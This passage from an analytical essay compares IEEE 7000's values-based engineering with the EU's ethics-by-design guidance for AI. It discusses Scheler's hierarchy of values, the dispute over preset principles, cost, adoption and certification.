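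Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate the difficulty with two voice assistants. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", the American assistant Alexa replied "I wish I had arms to cuddle you", while the Russian assistant from Yandex replied "No one said life is a fun event". The first reply promotes compassion and the second toughness. Spiekermann and Winkler write that the right reply depends on the values one wants to pass on with the system. This advice is practical, but it leaves the decision to the designers, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the order of values does not depend on anyone's wishes.

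*Material Value Ethics in a Model Process for Values-Based Design* (Barford, 2021) gives a fuller defence. Barford, an engineer and another member of the working group, explains that Scheler placed values on five levels. Pleasure is the lowest, followed by usefulness, the ennobling of human character, and then the good, the beautiful and the true. The highest is the sacred, which covers aspirations such as justice and peace and does not require religious belief. On this account, people share the same values but feel them differently because of culture and experience, so disagreement is normal. However, the levels are too broad to guide a choice between the two voice assistants, because compassion and toughness both concern character.

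Barford also considers whether a standard can adopt Scheler's ethics and still ask questions from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, which are not fully compatible with it. Barford answers that the team uses these theories only as viewpoints for finding values, not to decide what is ethical.

The same reply answers much of the objection to Scheler. A team can ask the three questions, write requirements and test the system without believing that values exist independently of opinion. Ranking is harder to separate from the theory, but a team can apply the seven criteria in the final standard without using Scheler's levels. The dispute therefore matters more for VBE, which uses his hierarchy, than for the standard.

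Barford found another problem by comparing the draft standard with Scheler's account of moral action. The draft had activities that correspond to recognising a situation, imagining possible outcomes, choosing one and carrying it out, but none for what people feel while acting or after they succeed or fail. Barford thought the draft was right to omit feelings because they are not a proper subject for a standard, but argued that organisations should still pay attention to them. Feelings can be a sign of whether a project has achieved its aims, and they affect whether engineers and managers will want to use the method again. A reaction like the telemedicine chief executive's unwillingness to hear bad news can decide whether they will.

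VBE fills part of the gap. After launch, the team can check whether the expected values have appeared, record the results in the Value Register and begin another analysis if something has gone wrong. The organisation learns more from this about the effects on stakeholders than about the engineers' experience.

### Cost, partners and managers

Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge that IEEE 7000 requires service partners who are willing to give access to their systems. They add that such partners are often unavailable, because modern services depend on components from many companies. The organisation may then have to give up a preferred supplier or build a component itself, and its investors must accept the expense.

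In return, they expect more ideas for the product and investments that last longer. The student study supports the first expectation, but the second remains a prediction because they do not compare the costs and returns of similar projects with and without VBE. The burden is also likely to vary widely. According to its abstract, the standard is for organisations of all sizes, but a government or a large manufacturer can demand access to a supplier's system, while a small company that rents standard cloud services usually has to accept the terms on offer.

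Barford notes that many companies cannot consult outside stakeholders about an unreleased product without risking their trade secrets. They can instead consult representatives who have agreed to confidentiality, or use personas. Personas at least remind a team that indirect stakeholders exist, but using them won't reveal objections that the team has not thought of. A company that relies on them therefore loses much of what VSD's empirical investigations were meant to provide.

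Managers also have considerable power over how values are ranked by importance to the organisation. Three of the seven criteria concern the leaders' personal maxims, the organisation's declared principles and its business mission. Managers could satisfy all three while favouring the values that suit their existing plans.

It makes sense to involve executives because they control budgets, and a ranking they reject is unlikely to affect the product. VBE also makes them sign the ranking, and existing law can require a value to be ranked higher, as happened with privacy in the telemedicine case. These safeguards protect values with legal backing better than those without it, such as trust between doctors. The first criterion requires stakeholders to agree that the system is good for society, but it has no rule for cases where a minority strongly disagrees. VSD's value dams include such a rule,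 and a team using IEEE 7000 could add it before the executives begin their ranking.

### A conforming process and an ethical product

An organisation conforms to IEEE 7000 by carrying out its processes. The abstract of the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition describes these as ways to "include consideration of ethical values" while developing a system. A team can consider a value carefully and still make a bad decision about it, or make a good decision that fails in practice, for instance if patients ignore a consent screen that the designers thought was clear.

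The edition's general notices, which accompany IEEE standards on any subject, similarly state that IEEE standards do not guarantee safety, security, health or environmental protection, and that complying with a standard does not amount to complying with the law. Much of this is routine legal caution, but it matters especially for a standard about ethics, because customers may take a claim of conformance as a moral judgement on the product.

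Defenders of the standard can reply that a sound process makes a good result more likely, and that the Value Register gives outsiders something to check. Spiekermann and Winkler also suggest that organisations could later use the thresholds in their ethical value requirements for testing and certification. If 45 of 50 patients can explain who will see their video recording, the company has evidence about the product as well as its documentation.

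However, the innovation team sets these thresholds itself. A company that required only 10 of the 50 patients to understand could pass its own test and have a complete, traceable record of doing so. To judge the product, an auditor would therefore have to ask whether the threshold was high enough and whether the people most likely to be harmed had any say in setting it.

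## Ethics by design in guidance and standards, 2018 to 2026

Under IEEE 7000, each team identifies the values that matter for its own system. While the working group was finishing the standard, researchers in two EU-funded projects were writing a method for AI that starts from six principles chosen in advance. They called it ethics by design, a phrase that was then new and had no settled meaning.

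### From a phrase to a method

Two papers at the same 2018 conference on AI and ethics had "ethics by design" in their titles but meant different things by it, as Jansen, Henschke and colleagues explain in *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Virginia Dignum and her colleagues associated it with AI systems that can reason about the ethics of their own decisions. Mathieu d'Aquin and his colleagues applied it to AI developers, who would build ethical principles into their work. In 2020 the World Economic Forum gave it a third meaning in a white paper on using behavioural economics and psychology to encourage ethical conduct within companies.

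The European method uses "ethics by design" in d'Aquin's sense. Brey and Dainow (2023), in *Ethics by design for artificial intelligence*, judge that neither 2018 paper contained a full method that developers could use. Before such a method existed, the European Parliament declared in a 2019 resolution that any AI model in use "should have ethics by design".

The two projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, set out to supply the method that year. SHERPA produced the first version and SIENNA improved it. *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* (Resseguier, Brey and colleagues, 2021) reports that the people SIENNA consulted had said AI already had enough high-level principles and needed practical instructions. SHERPA's policy recommendation, *Ethics by Design*, asked the European Commission for training and for guidelines that specify who should do what.

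The result was *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), a guidance note of 25 November 2021 for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. It was written by Philip Brey, of the University of Twente, and Brandt Dainow, a computer scientist who also sat on the IEEE 7000 working group. The note describes its method as "not mandatory for Horizon Europe applicants and beneficiaries". Applicants with AI projects must meet the programme's research ethics standards, but they can do so in other ways.

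The note is not official EU guidance, according to its own disclaimer, although Brey and Dainow call it "the EU's official guideline document" in their 2023 paper. The published text still contains two drafting comments, one of them a suggestion for improving the section on data. IEEE 7000, by contrast, went through repeated balloting and revision.

### How the European method works

The six principles are respect for human agency; privacy and data governance; fairness; individual, social and environmental well-being; transparency; and accountability and oversight. Dainow and Brey took them mainly from the ethics guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. They then arranged the method in five layers, from the most abstract to the most concrete:

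1. **Principles**, such as transparency.
2. **Ethical requirements**, the conditions that a system must meet to respect the principles.
3. **Guidelines**, most of them tasks for particular points in development.
4. **Development methodologies**, such as Agile. Each team maps the tasks onto the way it already works.
5. **Tools and methods**, such as Datasheets for Datasets, a way of documenting the data used to build a system.

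To make the mapping possible, the method divides AI development into six general phases. Teams can repeat or rearrange them.

One requirement under transparency is that people must know when they are dealing with an AI. Suppose a clinic is developing a chatbot to book appointments. Combining the guidance note with the worked example in Brey and Dainow, its developers would have the following work to do:

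| Phase | Work on this requirement |
|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | Reject any aim that depends on deceiving patients, and check that the objectives leave room for transparency |
| Specification of requirements | Require a way of informing patients that they are talking to an AI, and require that the interface and output should not pass for human |
| High-level design | Check every planned feature for its potential to mislead, and design the notification |
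| Data collection and preparation | No task specific to this requirement |
| Detailed design and development | Build the notification |
| Testing and evaluation | Test whether the notification works and whether patients understand it |

The last test matters because a label may not be enough. Dainow and Brey point out that some people do not know what "chatbot" means. If test patients thought a receptionist had answered them, the developers should treat the misunderstanding as seriously as a software bug and fix it. However, Dainow and Brey set no pass mark, so the clinic would have to decide how many patients must understand, just as a team using IEEE 7000 sets its own thresholds.

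How much a requirement matters depends on the system. For example, a system that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision, while one that manages appointments has less need to. If developers believe they cannot technically meet a relevant requirement, its importance affects whether the project should be approved. A project whose basic aim conflicts with the principles should not go ahead.

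Organisations also need people with the authority to enforce decisions about ethics. In a small company, a senior developer could do this part-time. This role has more authority than the Value Lead in IEEE 7000.

The full method has 63 tasks, although not all will apply to every system. Brey and Dainow answer the complaint that this is too cumbersome by noting that a project can take several person-years. Even half a percent of that time, they write, could amount to "weeks, if not months". But half a percent of ten person-years is about two and a half weeks, and a team that had to complete all 63 tasks in that time would need to finish roughly five every working day. A realistic budget would have to be larger, at least for a first project.

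### How much the method owes to VSD

The strongest acknowledgement of VSD is in the version that Brey and Dainow wrote for SIENNA, which Resseguier and colleagues published as an annex to their report. Brey and Dainow call ethics by design "an example of the Value Sensitive Design approach" and cite Friedman, Kahn and Borning. The sentence is missing from the Commission's guidance note, which mentions neither VSD nor IEEE 7000 but does name the IEEE among the organisations whose work on values informed its principles.

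In its general guidance on emerging technologies, SIENNA credits Friedman and her colleagues as arguably the first to base a design approach on the idea that technologies can have embedded values. A surveillance camera, for instance, tends to harm privacy and benefit security across its uses. SIENNA places VSD in a wider family of approaches called design for values, and uses "ethics by design" for those that concentrate on moral values and leave out aesthetic or economic ones.

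Two years later, Brey and Dainow suggested that the concept may instead be a generalisation of privacy by design, the practice of building privacy protection into a system from the start. They contrasted their method with VSD, saying that VSD deals with information systems in general and theirs with AI. They made the same distinction for IEEE 7000 but called it "broadly compatible" with their method.

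Both accounts can be right. The name and the emphasis on preventing problems early resemble privacy by design, which the SIENNA version also used as a model, while the premise that designs embody values is credited to VSD. Dainow's place on the working group was a personal link between the European method and IEEE 7000, but it does not show that either text borrowed from the other. Their procedures also differ on the most important point, how to choose values.

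The European method is further from VSD on that point than IEEE 7000 is. Its experts have already chosen the values and translated them into requirements, although an organisation still has to interpret a value such as fairness for its own system. The method is closer to VSD in its concern for indirect stakeholders. Dainow and Brey recommend consulting the main groups that a system will affect "directly or indirectly", both when setting its objectives and during testing. They do not attribute this advice to VSD, so it may be a resemblance rather than a sign of influence. VSD's documented influence is more on the method's premise than on its procedure.

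### The dispute over preset values

Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, argues that a team should not begin with a list of values. She accepts that widely shared values such as privacy and transparency are basic hygiene for any system, but she thinks such lists are too short to cover what matters in a particular setting, and that reading one first narrows what a team sees. She was criticizing the lists of principles that companies and public bodies were publishing, but the objection also applies to the European method.

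Her evidence for the second point is an exercise with innovation management students in Vienna. They considered a system that would track customers' locations in a fashion store to help older people shop. One group, given a list of values that included privacy, identified privacy as the system's most important ethical challenge. Another group had no list but visited the store and talked to older customers. It concluded that the most important value the system could provide was help, such as quicker access to sales staff. The customers cared less about privacy if they received real help in return for their location data.

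The exercise is weak evidence against lists. The second group had no list, but it had also talked with the customers, and those conversations alone could explain the result. A fair test would send both groups to the store. The two answers also do not conflict, because privacy concerns the system's main danger and help is its main benefit. Spiekermann adds that privacy would again rank above help after a later check against the law. The first group had therefore used its list to find the value that would finally rank higher, though not what would make the system worth building.

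Brey and Dainow reply to the criticism that their method preselects its values. They chose the six values because international bodies broadly agree on them and because many correspond to human rights. Teams can add or remove values, but would have to work out the requirements and tasks for any new ones themselves. Brey and Dainow also think that defined tasks work better than asking engineers to deliberate like philosophers, because engineers generally lack the skills for ethical analysis.

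They then distinguish routine issues from special ones. Routine issues, such as biased data, are likely to arise in almost any AI project, and developers can handle them with standard tasks. Special issues are specific to a particular system and should be identified in an early ethical impact assessment, preferably with an ethicist working alongside the developers.

This is a good defence of lists for routine issues. International agreement that privacy matters is a sound reason to check every system for privacy problems, but it cannot show that the six principles cover everything. The method therefore relies on the impact assessment to find problems outside them, although the guidance note only recommends doing one. A team that skips it could complete every routine task and still miss the most important problem. Resseguier and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty in another annex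 to their report, where they warn that principles can be too abstract to deal with deep social and political issues and recommend paying more attention to context.

The trials of VBE suggest that each starting point can miss some values. In the telemedicine case, students noticed competition and distrust among doctors, which none of the six European principles names. But the students in Bednar and Spiekermann's study rarely thought of the environment, which a team using the European list would have had to consider.

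In practice, the two methods are more similar than the dispute suggests. IEEE 7000 has its own list of typical values in Annex G, and it requires teams to consider existing ethical guidelines when they rank values. The European guidance also recommends asking outside stakeholders which ethical issues they see. Much of the disagreement is about order. Spiekermann wants teams to meet stakeholders before they see any list, a sensible precaution if lists do narrow attention. Teams could still use a list afterwards to catch what the stakeholders had missed.

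Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel had already combined VSD with a list of principles in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (2021). They argued that machine learning makes VSD harder because people may not understand what a system has learned, and because a system that keeps adapting may lose the values its designers built in. They therefore added established principles for socially beneficial AI, from which designers derive more specific requirements, and extended VSD to the system's whole life so that designers can monitor and correct it. They illustrated the approach with a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Their proposal keeps VSD's attention to context, so at least some researchers working within VSD consider preset principles compatible with it.

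### Adoption on paper

In November 2022 IEEE 7000 became an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. According to its foreword, a joint committee of ISO and IEC adopted it by a fast-track procedure. The committee took over a text that the IEEE had prepared under its own editorial rules, so the new name does not mean that the standard was designed or tested a second time. Danish Standards has since issued a national edition of the ISO/IEC/IEEE text.

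The standard is also easy to find. The IEEE offers free copies, NATO includes it in a catalogue of standards, and StandICT.eu lists the original project under artificial intelligence. These listings make engineers more likely to come across the standard, but they don't show that anyone has followed it. As of August 2026, the IEEE showed no active projects for the working group, so no revision was under way.

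The AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) acknowledges VSD more clearly than any other recent European guidance. The institute, which brings together academics, companies, civil society groups and governments, says its process builds on VBE, which it describes as integrating the VSD tradition and the international standard. The process also draws on privacy by design and European programmes for responsible research. It begins with preparation inside the organisation and continues through five phases, from understanding the AI system to monitoring it after launch.

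The institute combines the two sides of the dispute over values by supplying an inventory of ethical principles and also asking organisations to find out what the people involved with a particular system value. It adopts the term "ethical value requirements" from VBE and recommends controls to keep the process in line with the standard. This is documented influence, whereas many AI guidelines show only an overlap in ideas. But the document is a proposal, and it blurs the history slightly by attributing VSD's conceptual, empirical and technical investigations to VBE as well.

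Certification could give companies a stronger reason to use such methods. Resseguier and colleagues proposed certifying AI products as ethical when developers complete them, and then certifying each installation separately, because a product can raise new problems in a new workplace. The IEEE's certification programme for AI, CertifAIEd, uses its own criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, so a CertifAIEd mark does not show that a company carried out the IEEE 7000 processes.

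The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of the same ethical concerns into legal duties. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must, with some exceptions, make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, so the clinic developing a chatbot would now have to address the issue whichever method it used. A company gains a legal presumption of compliance mainly by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following IEEE 7000 does not by itself provide that presumption, and its adoption by ISO and IEC does not make it a harmonised standard.

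### Evidence of use

There is less evidence that teams have used the European method than there is for VBE. In October 2021, just before the Commission's guidance note appeared, Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that there had been few use cases. They thought the method would need training and use beyond Horizon Europe to gain wide acceptance. SHERPA held two training courses that month, and 70 of the 140 people who registered attended. This shows some interest among researchers, but not whether they later changed how they built anything.

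Brey and Dainow's 2023 paper explains the method in detail but does not describe a project that followed it from start to finish. The nearest thing to an industrial example is an auditing framework from Google, which they present as a way to check that developers have met the method's requirements. The 2020 paper they cite, on auditing algorithms inside companies, shows that Google had developed procedures that could support ethics by design, but not that it had adopted the European method.
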